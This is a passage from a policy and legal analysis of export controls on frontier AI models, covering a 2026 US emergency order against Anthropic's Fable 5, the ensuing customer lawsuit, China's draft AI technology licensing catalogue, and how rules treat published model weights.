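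Is-informed letters also do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the June order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He denied that the order was "based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments are the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

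Speed and secrecy make sense for a single shipment. If BIS learns on Friday that a machine will leave on Monday for a missile laboratory, it can't spend months writing a rule, and only the seller and the laboratory need to know. The June order applied the same procedure to a product that Anthropic described as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Those users couldn't read the order's terms until Bloomberg published the letter four days later.

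A private letter to one company had begun to work like a rule for the industry, although other developers could not look up what it required. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary route for pre-release testing in the executive order of 2 June. On the day of the second letter, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing new models first to a small group of partners. HSF Kramer cites similar reports about OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

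BIS could have acted more publicly by using ECCN 0Y521, as Mayer Brown suggests. This is a holding category for items that BIS wants to control before it has written a permanent entry. Other developers could at least have learned from an entry there which technical features concerned the government.

### The two legal grounds

Lutnick cited section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. He also cited section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for an item subject to the EAR when there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

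Section 4817 is meant for emerging technologies, but it may not cover frontier models. It applies to technology that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item, and Lutnick did not identify any such item. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce would be treating a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used section 4817 before. The section also sets up an interagency process, with a period for public comment, for identifying emerging technologies, and the interim controls apply to technologies identified through it. If nobody had taken frontier models through that process, Commerce could not use the power, however new the models were.

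Section 744.22 addresses the government's fear, but it concerns military intelligence in particular countries, while the order also covered a hospital in Norway and a bank in Japan. Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses he had in mind. The government can reply that a Chinese intelligence officer is unlikely to register from Beijing under his own name, and that if the provider can't tell who its customers are, a ban on a few countries stops only honest users. This is a fair reason to extend the ban beyond the listed countries, but a much worse reason to include Anthropic's own Canadian engineers, since the company knew who they were.

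A simpler and more basic objection is that both provisions let Commerce require a licence for an export, re-export or transfer, but neither makes remote use an export. If remote use is not an export, the letter did not require a licence for it, and Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving its API customers while guarding the weights. The order worked whether or not it was lawful, because no sensible company would risk criminal penalties to test that theory on a Friday evening.

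*Harvard Law Review* also considers whether Anthropic could rely on the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak because the exclusion covers material that people may freely pass on. Almost anyone could use Fable 5, but nobody outside the company could download it.

ECCN 4E091 was a possible alternative power for Commerce, but it covered only model weights and BIS was not enforcing it. The entry was still in the regulations, although *Harvard Law Review* treats it as already gone.

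The Treasury's sanctions office comes closer to having the power to restrict foreign access to a model. Its Russian sanctions already extend to some cloud-based services, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) covers "transactions" and not only exports. But the Berman Amendment bars the government from using IEEPA to control "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. The Treasury also has no direct equivalent of the is-informed letter.

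### The government's best case

Rozenshtein, who is no admirer of the order, thinks that there is at least a facially plausible legal framework for it. The best version probably rests on the model's answers and goes like this:

1. Anthropic itself writes that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.
2. Fable 5 is the same model with stronger safeguards, and Amazon's researchers had found a gap in them.
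3. The EAR cover some equipment and software for conducting cyberattacks. An answer containing information necessary to develop or use such items is arguably controlled technology, and sending it to a user abroad is an export.
4. Officials can't know in advance which request will produce such an answer.
5. Until the safeguards improve, the only reliable way to stop those exports is to stop foreign access altogether.

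This avoids the problem of release, because the user clearly receives the answer. It is also consistent with the advisory opinions, which never covered providers exporting controlled technology. Mayer Brown is sceptical about the order's legal basis but accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear of foreign military intelligence a factual basis in the public record.

Commerce could also argue that access gives away part of the technology, because users can distill the model. *Harvard Law Review* argues that the law does not treat object code as source code merely because someone might laboriously reconstruct the source from it. That comparison helps only with foreign users inside the United States, since sending object code abroad is an ordinary export. Still, a customer who asks Fable 5 to summarise a contract is not distilling the model. The risk of distillation is a reason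 to watch for suspicious patterns of use and to cap volumes, but it doesn't make each conversation a transfer of the model.

Even the argument from answers is weak at its third and fifth steps. Lutnick's letter targets the models without specifying categories of output or the controlled items that output would help to make. Under this argument, export controls would also reach far beyond frontier models, because any chatbot, however small, that gave a foreign user controlled technical information would be exporting it.

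As for the fifth step, Anthropic reports that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities as in Amazon's report, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. If that is right, a Chinese intelligence officer could have got the same results from a Chinese model at the time. But Anthropic ran these tests itself, and it badly wanted the order lifted.

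The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, shows why that evidence may not settle the matter. A government can ask what a model adds to the abilities already available elsewhere, or it can ask only whether the model has a dangerous ability. Anthropic's evidence is a strong defence under the first test but irrelevant under the second. Hoefer adds that officials will find the second, broader test easier to apply because they don't need to know what every other model can do. The best argument for that test, which he also gives, is that nobody can take back an ability once it has spread.

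The official who spoke to Axios gave another purpose, saying the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems. That may justify a short delay, but it is a reason to keep the model from everyone, including Americans, and export law was not written to restrict access at home.

The order was probably defensible as applied to the model's weights, and therefore to employees who could read them. Applying it to ordinary users depended on a reading of "export" that BIS had rejected in 2009 and 2014.

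### The Legion suit and judicial review

Anthropic did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech did. The American company, which makes litigation software, filed suit in the federal court in Washington on 23 June, as The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported. It had been building Fable 5 into products that draft and manage cases, and it employs developers who work from Canada.

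Legion asked the court to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argues that the order exceeds the powers granted by ECRA and IEEPA (MLex, *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US*, 2026) and that no current export classification covers cloud access to a model. It also claims that the models are informational materials. This last claim matters less because Lutnick relied on ECRA, which does not contain the Berman Amendment's exemption for such materials.

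Legion also has to show that the government caused its loss, because Anthropic switched the models off. In its complaint, quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*, Legion says that "Anthropic took no independent action to restrict Legion's access". Legion says Anthropic complied under threat of enforcement.

Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the filing, and no ruling in the case appears to have followed. The withdrawal makes a ruling less likely, because American courts normally decline to decide disputes about orders that no longer have any effect. They make exceptions when a government could easily repeat what it did or stopped only because someone sued, and Legion could cite Kessler's remark about tools at BIS's disposal to argue for one. Even so, a court may never rule on the first emergency order against a model, and an order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court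 can decide the case.

ECRA further narrows the grounds for challenging a decision. Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires notice and comment for many rules and lets a court strike down a decision as "arbitrary and capricious". Section 4821 of ECRA exempts export control functions from those provisions. A company therefore can't win just by showing that BIS ignored evidence about comparable models, which might be its strongest argument against an ordinary agency.

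It can still argue that BIS acted outside its statutory powers ("ultra vires") or violated the Constitution. Lawfare makes this argument about a different national security statute, whose ban on judicial review sounds absolute. On its reading, the ban protects only actions taken under the statute, not actions that fall wholly outside it. The same logic should apply to ECRA. This may be why Legion's complaint stresses the limits of the government's authority. Such a case is hard to win, however, because judges usually want a clear excess of power, not just a doubtful reading of the law. A doubtful reading might survive on the question of whether remote use is an export.

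### The Remote Access Security Act

The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026, five months before the order. The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR, as well as their export. According to WilmerHale, BIS had pressed for the bill. It had not become law by 18 November 2026. If the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

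Critics of the June order cite the bill as evidence against it, arguing that the House would not have voted to give BIS a power it already had. The argument has some force, especially since BIS had asked for the power. But legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and courts are generally wary of drawing conclusions from a bill that only one chamber has approved. The advisory opinions are better evidence because in them BIS interpreted its own rules.

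BIS did not wait for the Senate before acting on chips. Its November 2026 rule requires licences for hardware destined for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS's authority to do this is also open to challenge, but it is somewhat firmer than its authority over a model behind an API, which has not moved. The chips physically left the United States or are otherwise subject to the EAR, and BIS treats a change in their use as an in-country transfer.

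If the bill became law, BIS could regulate remote use of a model even if that use did not count as an export. BIS would still have to show that the model is an item subject to the EAR. This is fairly easy if the item is the weights, but harder if it is "the model" in some looser sense, as in Lutnick's letter. The power to regulate remote access also would not determine which models are dangerous enough to control.

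### Models trained abroad on American chips

Anthropic's models are American, so the June order did not raise the question of foreign developers. The foreign direct product rule extends American export law to items made abroad with specified American technology or software, or in plants that depend on equipment derived from that technology or software. The rule lets the United States control advanced chips made in Taiwan, because the factories use American chipmaking tools and the chips' designers use American software.

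BIS went further in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. Weights trained abroad could become subject to the EAR if the developer used advanced chips that were also subject to US export controls.

Suppose a French company trained a closed model on Nvidia chips in Norway, using 2 × 10^26 operations, and then wanted to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. BIS could have claimed jurisdiction over the weights, even though no American had ever handled them, because the model was the product of chips under US export controls and exceeded the threshold in ECCN 4E091. BIS never enforced this part of the framework either.

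The claim is very broad, since most of the world's leading developers use chips that depend on American technology. It would also be hard to enforce. A file of weights does not show which chips produced it, so BIS would need records from data centres in other countries, whose governments might refuse to hand them over. The main sanction would be the threat to cut off chip sales, which becomes less effective as other suppliers appear. The rule also would not have stopped a Chinese laboratory from publishing its weights, because published weights were exempt.

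The rule would not have solved the problem of remote access either. It could make a French model subject to the EAR, but a customer in Brazil who used the model through an API would still receive only its answers rather than the model itself.

### What a statute would have to settle

Congress, or the legislature of any country with similar laws, would have to specify separately whether a model's weights, its answers and access to it are controlled. Weights are the simplest case, because the law can name them as a controlled item in any file format and treat giving someone the means to copy them as a transfer. For access, it would be better to create a new regulated act, with its own definition of who is using what, than to stretch the word "export". Particular answers, such as working attack code, should probably stay under the rules for the technology they contain, whichever model produced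 them.

The statute has to restrict access by either location or nationality. A provider can estimate a customer's location, though imperfectly, but usually doesn't know the customer's nationality. A rule based on nationality therefore requires identity checks for everyone, including Americans, and providers need time to build them. If the law requires these checks within 90 minutes, the provider will switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did. The statute needs to treat the developer's own staff differently, because their employer already knows who they are.

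The law must also specify what officials have to find before they act. Hoefer observes that CAISI already tests frontier models, but no published standard says which findings lead to which restrictions. Both of his approaches can be used, because weights and access call for different degrees of caution. Nobody can recall weights once they are exported, so it is reasonable to control their export when a model has a dangerous ability, even if a rival model may have it too. Access can be cut off at any time, so before a regulator cuts off users worldwide, it should have to show that the model adds something to what they can already get elsewhere. The order should cover only the danger that officials have found. If that danger is military intelligence use in named countries, officials should explain why restricting access only in those countries would not be enough.

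The regulator will still sometimes face real emergencies. A statute could let it act at once by private letter, provided that it gives the developer its technical evidence and publishes the terms within days. The order would lapse after, say, 30 days unless the regulator renewed it with reasons. Anthropic and the government settled the June dispute in only 18 days. Such a short order would usually expire before a court could rule on it, so the law would have to let courts rule afterwards, and let customers as well as the developer bring the case. Judges would need access to classified evidence and the power to review whether the facts supported the order, which ECRA now largely denies them.

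The legislature should also decide openly whether to claim legal power over foreign models trained on the country's chips. If it does, it should expect other countries to claim the same power over models trained with their technology.

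## Licensing the export of a model

A licensing procedure requires a developer to get permission before sending a controlled model abroad. The fullest current example is Announcement No. 48 of 16 October 2026, in which China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed additions to the catalogue of controlled technologies. The proposed bans and licence requirements are still in draft, but companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies since the day the ministries published the announcement.

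Comments closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have issued a final list by early December. Yulchon's *China Moves To Expand Export Controls* (2026), dated 1 December, still treats the scope as undecided, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated 3 December, calls the changes a proposed amendment. The licensing rules may therefore change, and registration continues until the final list takes effect.

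### What the draft bans and what it licenses

The ministries would ban the export of six of the 23 AI items to any customer and require a licence for the other 17, according to Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The bans cover technology that generates malicious code and disguises it from defences, if it meets set thresholds and could be used to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. They also cover high-performance agents meant mainly for such systems, some deepfake-detection equipment, and large models offered as a service after being trained on China's "core data", the most sensitive class under its data laws.

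The items that need a licence are more varied. According to Akin, they include the core technology of the largest or highest-ranked models, certain agents, tools that find software vulnerabilities, voice recognition, translation between Chinese and minority languages, chip designs, and software that coordinates clusters of more than 10,000 AI chips.

A model of any size can also need a licence if it was trained on "important data" and is offered as a service. China's cyberspace regulator defines such data as information whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety, according to The Straits Times. Sending the weights abroad is enough to trigger the requirement, even if the data stays in China. Jincheng Tongda & Neal describe two exclusions. One is for important data that anyone can lawfully obtain from public sources. The other is for models in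 which important data makes up no more than 0.1 per cent of the training data. This second exclusion applies only if the developer takes security measures, the model does not reproduce the data in its answers, and the data has not substantially improved research on core technology in its field.

### Classifying the model

The exporter decides whether its technology is on the list, although MOFCOM invites companies that find this difficult to consult the two ministries. Self-classification spares officials thousands of easy cases, and the developer knows its model best, but the developer bears the risk of an honest mistake.

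A regulator can reduce that risk by issuing rulings on request, as BIS does for American exporters. It could also classify the largest models itself and leave developers to classify the rest. Either option helps only if the regulator answers before the developer has to deliver the model, so it should set itself a deadline.

*AI 企业出海（三）* by 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026) explains that Chinese exporters also have to check the separate dual-use rules, which overlap only partly with the technology catalogue. For example, MOFCOM will require dual-use licences for certain robots from 29 December 2026. UA.News' *China to restrict exports of robots and components from December 29* (2026) reports that these controls also cover software for walking robots, including systems for training their AI models. A robotics company could therefore need a licence even if Announcement No. 48 lists none of its technology.

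### Registering or applying

Until the final catalogue takes effect, an exporter of a listed technology must register on MOFCOM's website before it does any of the following:

- transfers ownership of the technology abroad, for example by selling the intellectual property;
- licenses technology in China for use abroad;
- lets the owner or "actual controller" of technology in China change to a foreign person or company;
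- exports in any other way for which MOFCOM has expressly required registration.

This includes exports that had begun by 16 October but were not complete. A developer that signed a contract in September and still has weights to deliver must register.

Registration is a filing, so the exporter doesn't have to wait for approval (National Law Review, 2026). The exporter still needs any licence that was already required. ChinaTalk found no similar interim system in earlier revisions of the catalogue, and suggests that Beijing wants better data before it decides what to license. That seems sensible for a trade that customs officers can't see. But a filing doesn't stop a dangerous export unless an official reads it in time and has some other power to intervene.

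The next step up is an automatic licence. The exporter still has to apply, but MOFCOM promises to issue the licence more or less as soon as the application is filed. It proposes this treatment for, among others, Chinese companies' own computing centres abroad, joint research that uses foreign resources, and work on international standards. The regulator gets a record of each export and could still refuse one, while the exporter faces little extra burden. National Law Review notes that MOFCOM has yet to define who is eligible or how to apply.

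For other restricted technology, the exporter needs an individual licence, which China grants in two stages. The exporter must first obtain a letter of intent before it negotiates substantive terms or signs a contract. After signing, it applies for the export licence, and the contract takes effect only when MOFCOM issues that licence. China's technology trade regulations allow 30 working days for the first decision and 15 for the second.

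Asking this early keeps companies from signing contracts that the government will forbid. But a developer competing with foreign rivals has to tell its customer that it can't discuss terms yet. A regulator could instead let companies sign contracts that are conditional on a licence, which is common practice under the American rules. This is quicker for the exporter, and the regulator loses little as long as the weights stay in the country until it decides.

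### What the exporter must disclose

MOFCOM asks for basic information about the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the export. An exporter sending several technologies to one recipient at the same time can list them on one form. According to ChinaTalk, the form also covers the technology's code in the catalogue, its end use and secrecy grade, and the circumstances of any export made without a contract.

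These questions would suit a battery-making process as well as a model. None of them concerns how the recipient will protect the file, although theft from the recipient may be the likeliest way for the weights to reach someone the regulator would have refused. For a model, a regulator should also ask:

- which version the exporter is sending, identified by a digital fingerprint of the file;
- where the recipient will store and run it, and who will hold the decryption keys;
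- how the model performed in tests of dangerous abilities with its safeguards off;
- whether the recipient may fine-tune the model or pass it on.

The regulator can usefully ask for the export's expected value too, but it is a poor measure of the danger, because a company may send its most capable model to a subsidiary without charge.

### Who reviews the application

In China, MOFCOM and the Ministry of Science and Technology jointly decide on applications to export restricted technology. In the United States, several departments normally review an application. Officials must resolve it or refer it to the president within 90 days, a limit that does not count some delays, such as time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant.

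Several agencies should review an application because each sees a different risk. A trade ministry may know nothing about pathogens, and a defence ministry has little reason to care about a lost sale. But if every agency can veto an application, the most cautious one decides. It is better for one agency to decide after hearing the others, with a fixed deadline for their advice and a way to appeal to a higher authority when they disagree.

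The law should also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a decision. The default should be refusal for weights, because nobody can recall a file once it has been exported. Automatic approval would be reasonable for an update to a model that the recipient already has.

Applicants also need to know the grounds for refusal. MOFCOM has listed situations that qualify for easier treatment, but its published answers do not say when it will refuse an ordinary application. Its spokesperson talks mostly about security, but Cui Fan, a professor quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), says that updating the catalogue helps to prevent certain cutting-edge technologies from being "cherry-picked". If the aim is security, an applicant should show that its customer is trustworthy and will guard the file, but that evidence won't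 help if the aim is to keep a commercial lead, since a trustworthy customer may still be a competitor.

### Conditions, records and penalties

A regulator unwilling to approve an export outright can attach conditions to the licence. The best conditions for a model are ones that officials can check or the exporter can enforce technically. For example, the licence could require the recipient to run the model only on named servers, with the exporter holding the keys. A promise not to copy the file is much weaker. The licence should also require the recipient to report a planned change of owner, and to delete the model before the change unless the regulator agrees to it.

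American exporters generally have to keep records for five years. For a model, the useful records are the fingerprint of the file, the logs of who had access to it, and the reasoning behind the classification. Chinese developers also have a reason to keep dated evidence, because the draft counts a model's place in the world's top ten "at the time of export", as National Law Review translates it. A developer may have to prove years later where its model ranked on that day.

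China's technology trade regulations allow unlicensed exporters to be prosecuted. In less serious cases, officials can confiscate the illegal income and fine the exporter one to five times that amount. Fines based on income work well for sales but badly for transfers that earn nothing, so a law on models also needs fixed fines. Announcement No. 48 itself sets no penalty for failing to register, so a company that is unsure whether its model is on the list may well decide not to register.

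### Manus and the change of owner

The requirement to register a change of controller responds to a recent case. Manus, an AI agent developed in China, attracted great attention in spring 2025. That summer the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2–2.5 billion, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (荣, 2026). A research institute at Fudan University called this kind of move "bathing" before going abroad, meaning that the company washes off its Chinese origin.

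Chinese ministries began investigating within two weeks of the news. In April 2026 the office for security reviews of foreign investment, part of China's planning agency, prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it. In August Manus announced that it had ended the arrangement and was independent again.

China already had a way to stop the sale, but used it only after the parties had made their deal. Undoing a purchase returns the shares, but the buyer's engineers still know any code they have read. This is a good reason to require companies to report a sale before it happens.

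ChinaTalk concludes that the new trigger effectively codifies the Manus case, that similar deals would need an export licence, and that companies could no longer escape Chinese jurisdiction by moving to another country. This may go too far. The trigger applies when technology *in China* comes under foreign ownership or control. If a Singapore company already owns the technology, its sale to an American one arguably changes nothing in China. On that reading, the company would have to register when it moved to Singapore, and a regulator that missed the move could not use the trigger to control the later sale. MOFCOM could close the gap by issuing a notice that requires such sales to be registered, but it would then have to enforce that requirement against a foreign company.

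An outbound investment rule that took effect on 1 July 2026 may help with the first move. 荣 says it controls what companies do with their staff and shares, while the catalogue lists the technologies the state wants to protect.

The term "actual controller" is harder to interpret. Chinese company law uses it for someone who can direct a company's conduct in practice, but National Law Review notes that the announcement does not adopt this definition. A foreign investor that buys a minority stake would not normally trigger registration, although a right to appoint managers or veto decisions might change that. The announcement also does not mention variable interest entities, in which a foreign holding company controls a Chinese business through contracts instead of shares. Many Chinese technology companies use this structure to raise money abroad. Arguably, a foreign company already controls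 their technology, so selling the holding company to another foreign buyer might not count as a change of control.

### One model, four routes

Suppose a Chinese developer has an unpublished model with 2.4 trillion parameters, trained without core or important data. The model is above the draft's parameter threshold, so its weights would need an export licence. According to 荣, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is in a similar position because it is large enough and its weights are not public. The developer considers four ways to earn revenue abroad.

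| Route | What foreigners receive | Registration now | Licence under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service from servers in China | Answers | Probably not | No |
| Licensed weights | A copy of the model | Yes | Yes, with a letter of intent first |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | Answers, but a copy of the model sits abroad | Unclear | Yes, possibly automatic |
| Sale of the company | Control of the model, even if no file moves | Yes | Probably |

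**The hosted service** is the easiest case. Customers in Germany send requests to servers in China, and the weights stay in China. MOFCOM has said that using a restricted model through an API, app or website falls outside the control on large models. But Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that if the developer also sends a customer its source code to help with a technical problem, that transfer needs its own check. MOFCOM's answer also covers only restricted models. If the developer had trained the model on core data, the export ban would apply, and MOFCOM did not say in that answer that foreigners could still use the API.

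**Licensing the weights** gives the German customer a copy to run on its own machines. The developer must currently register the export, and under the draft it would need an individual licence. Keeping the intellectual property doesn't exempt the developer, because the customer can use the technology independently.

The developer might use **a cloud abroad**, copying the weights to its own data centre in Frankfurt to give German customers faster answers. The draft treats the copying as an export, but the developer may be able to get an automatic licence because it keeps control of the weights. It might not qualify if it rented the servers from Amazon, since MOFCOM refers to a company's "own" cloud and similar situations where the risk is relatively controllable.

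It's less clear whether the developer has to register the Frankfurt deployment today. The developer keeps ownership, doesn't license the weights to anyone and remains under the same control, so none of the three specific triggers applies. But if a German subsidiary runs the data centre under licence from its parent, the licensing trigger applies. A careful developer would register in both cases.

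**Selling the company** to an American buyer would require registration even if the servers, staff and weights all stayed in Beijing. ChinaTalk expects such a sale to need a licence once the catalogue is final, but MOFCOM mentions changes of control only in the registration rules. The buyer would also face the investment review that stopped Meta. Approval under one procedure would not guarantee approval under the other.

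A developer can therefore avoid most of the licensing requirements by hosting the model in its own country and giving foreign customers remote access. This also suits the regulator, because remote access is easier to withdraw than a copy of the model that has already been sent abroad.

### The American licensing policy

According to Mondaq, exporters needed a licence for every destination under ECCN 4E091, the American entry for unpublished weights. BIS would review applications with a presumption of denial for all countries outside a short list of close allies, meaning that officials would start from refusal and the applicant would have to persuade them otherwise.

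For the allies, BIS created a licence exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization. A developer could send weights to a company in a listed country without applying for a licence if the company's ultimate parent also had its headquarters in a listed country. It could also send them to such a company's premises elsewhere, except in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, but only if the storage site met security conditions. The exporter had to certify and report its use of the exception.

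Under the exception, a Canadian bank could have received the weights in Toronto and, with stricter conditions, at its data centre in Brazil. A Brazilian bank would have needed a licence and could have expected a refusal. A Chinese company's subsidiary in London could not have used the exception.

The headquarters test is sensible because a parent company can usually obtain whatever its subsidiary holds. But if a Chinese group bought the Canadian bank after the export, the bank would keep the old weights even though it no longer qualified for new ones. A change of owner abroad matters as much as one at home, and the regulator can deal with it only by attaching a condition to the original export.

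The policy also applied the presumption of denial to many friendly countries. A hospital in India or Switzerland would have faced it, because neither country was on the list of allies. A worldwide licence requirement for weights is easy to defend, since a recipient anywhere can pass on a copy, but a worldwide presumption of denial is harder to defend. It gives a well-secured buyer in an unlisted country little chance to show that it can protect the weights, and pushes that buyer towards a supplier in another country.

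China's draft has no list of allies, but the members of the World AI Cooperation Organization may come to serve as one, because MOFCOM promises easier exports for joint projects among them.

The American policy was more lenient toward employees. A company headquartered in the United States or a listed country needed no deemed-export licence for its "permanent regular employees". An American developer could let a Chinese engineer on its permanent staff read the weights in California, although it couldn't send the same file to China. A Chinese contractor or visiting researcher did not qualify. The June 2026 order to Anthropic, by contrast, covered its foreign staff from the start.

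There is a real risk that an employee will copy the weights and leave, or act for a foreign government. But citizenship is a poor guide to who will do this, and a licence application doesn't prevent theft. Limiting how many people can read the whole file, and logging what they do with it, also protects against theft by citizens. Announcement No. 48 differs again in that none of its specific triggers mentions foreign staff working inside China.

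### Where licensing goes wrong

The first problem is that exporters have to apply vague definitions without help. MOFCOM leaves "lightweight" models that run on a customer's own phone or computer outside the control, but it hasn't said how light they must be, so a developer could compress a very large model slightly and call it lightweight. The entries for agents set numerical thresholds, but whether an agent meets them depends on the tasks that the examiner picks. According to 荣, one way for an agent to qualify is to plan chains of at least 20 subtasks, with 80 per cent accuracy in breaking down the task and 90 per cent success in the subtasks. The same agent might score 95 per cent on booking hotels and 40 per cent on repairing software.

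Akin considers it unsettled which technologies and activities companies must register. Cautious companies will register everything, which makes the important filings harder to find, while others will risk not registering. A regulator can avoid much of this by publishing worked examples, answering classification questions within, say, ten working days, and not punishing companies that follow its answers.

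Slow review is a bigger problem for models than for machine tools. China's two-stage review can take 45 working days, or nine weeks, even if officials meet both deadlines. A developer that revises its model every few weeks might receive a licence for a version it no longer sells. It could deliver the old version, but the customer would miss improvements, including security fixes.

More models will need licences as models grow. In September, Alibaba announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times. That is far above the draft's threshold. To keep up, a regulator could license the export of a family of models to a named customer for a year. The developer would report each update but apply again only if tests showed a new dangerous ability, or if the customer's ownership or security changed.

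Transfers inside a company group are the hardest to fit into this system. A Chinese developer may share code and weights with its Singapore office every day, without a contract, a price or a delivery date. An engineer in Singapore who opens the company's shared repository may be receiving an export. ChinaTalk suggests that MOFCOM's question about exports without a contract may be about this kind of sharing, but the published triggers refer to transfers of ownership, licences and changes of control.

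Requiring an individual licence each time a company sends model weights or related technology to its own foreign offices would stop the offices from working together. A complete exemption would let the company move its model abroad piece by piece and then sell the foreign office. The European Union already has a general authorisation for sending some controlled software and technology to subsidiaries in certain countries. A similar licence for models could name the offices and staff roles with access, require logs, and limit how many complete copies of the weights leave the country. The licence should end before any foreign office with a copy is sold, so that the regulator can decide whether the buyer may have the model.

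## Models whose weights are published

An export licence names a recipient, but a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot name one because anyone can download them, including people the regulator would have refused. People who download the weights have not promised to guard them, report a change of owner or delete them later.

The copies are also too numerous to trace. An official at China's industry ministry put total downloads of Chinese open-source models above 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026). That exceeds the world's population, so many are probably repeat downloads by automated systems. The regulator also can't rely on the safeguards a developer has trained into the model. The UK AI Security Institute found that training on a few dozen examples can remove them in minutes, according to Gomes'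 *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

The regulator's one firm chance to act therefore comes before the upload.

### How current rules treat publication

American export law mostly does not control models whose weights are published. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not cover published software and technology, and ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* gives this as the reason why ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights, left out open weights. Under the EAR, software is published once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting it on a public website is enough. According to Mondaq, the result depends on the model's licence. A developer that lets anyone download its weights but forbids users to share them may not have published them in this sense.

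The exclusion for published material makes sense for research. A physicist can present a paper to foreigners at a conference without asking the Commerce Department for permission, and officials don't spend time licensing what anyone can read in a library. The result is odd for weights, because while ECCN 4E091 was in the regulations, a developer needed a licence to send a covered model to one secure hospital in Switzerland but not to publish the same file for the whole world.

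The entry is gone, but the exclusion for published weights remains, and it also limits BIS's emergency powers. BIS can send an is-informed letter only about items subject to the EAR, so a letter cannot restrict weights that are already published. It is less clear whether a letter that arrives the day before publication would restrict them. BIS could argue that the weights are still unpublished and that uploading them is an export. The developer could reply that the EAR let it publish its own software without permission. Nobody seems to have tested either argument.

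MOFCOM proposes a similar exclusion for technology already in the public domain. A developer would still need a licence to publish a new model above the thresholds, but MOFCOM would grant it automatically, allowing exports "to proceed upon registration" (Global Times, *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*). Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn companies not to treat this as an exemption already in force.

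Developers already have to register, though. The published triggers for registration don't mention open-source release, but an open licence lets people abroad use Chinese technology, which is probably enough to require it. According to ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and completed open-source releases and foreign licensing by 22 October, six days after the announcement. The claim comes from a social media account of China's state broadcaster, which has a reason to show the system working smoothly.

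The Chinese approach is lenient for now, but it lets MOFCOM intervene before a model is uploaded, which BIS cannot do. Publication needs a licence, and officials could stop granting it automatically if a model worried them. The automatic licence also seems to be unavailable for the six AI technologies that the draft would ban, since banned technologies cannot be licensed.

### The rush to publish

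A rule that exempts weights that are already public gives developers a reason to publish before it takes effect. According to ChinaTalk, the Chinese draft creates this incentive. A laboratory with a 3-trillion-parameter model nearly ready can release it now and keep the weights permanently outside the controls, or finish testing and risk needing a licence. The automatic licence weakens this incentive only if developers believe it will stay automatic.

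A ban would make the incentive to publish early much stronger. Suppose a government announces in October that it will forbid the publication of certain models from January. A developer that had planned to publish in March, after three more months of safety work, may instead publish in December without that work, so the ban would have made the release more dangerous.

A regulator can reduce this problem by imposing a temporary filing requirement from the day it announces the rule, as China did with registration. Filing alone doesn't stop anything, so the requirement would have to include a short waiting period during which officials could object.

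So far, the visible reaction in China has mostly been caution. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without its weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot AI reduced their new models' offensive cyber abilities. These companies may be more worried about the proposed ban on attack tools than about the licensing thresholds. Alibaba also has a commercial reason to keep its best model closed, since customers then have to pay Alibaba to use it.

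### The encryption precedent

The United States has tried to control the publication of software before. Until 1996 the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition, and a company needed a licence to export it. The government wanted its intelligence agencies to keep reading foreign communications.

US officials readily approved mass-market programs for export with weak encryption keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. Netscape therefore made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for Americans and another with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 a French student broke a message protected by the foreign version in eight days, using computers at his research institute and nearby universities.

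President Clinton transferred export control of commercial encryption software to the Commerce Department at the end of 1996, but denied it the EAR's exclusion for published software. He reasoned in the order that the government controlled the software because of what it could do, regardless of any information it contained. Exporting source code on a disk required a licence, but exporting the same code in a printed book did not. Volunteers in Europe therefore bought the printed source code of the encryption program PGP, scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

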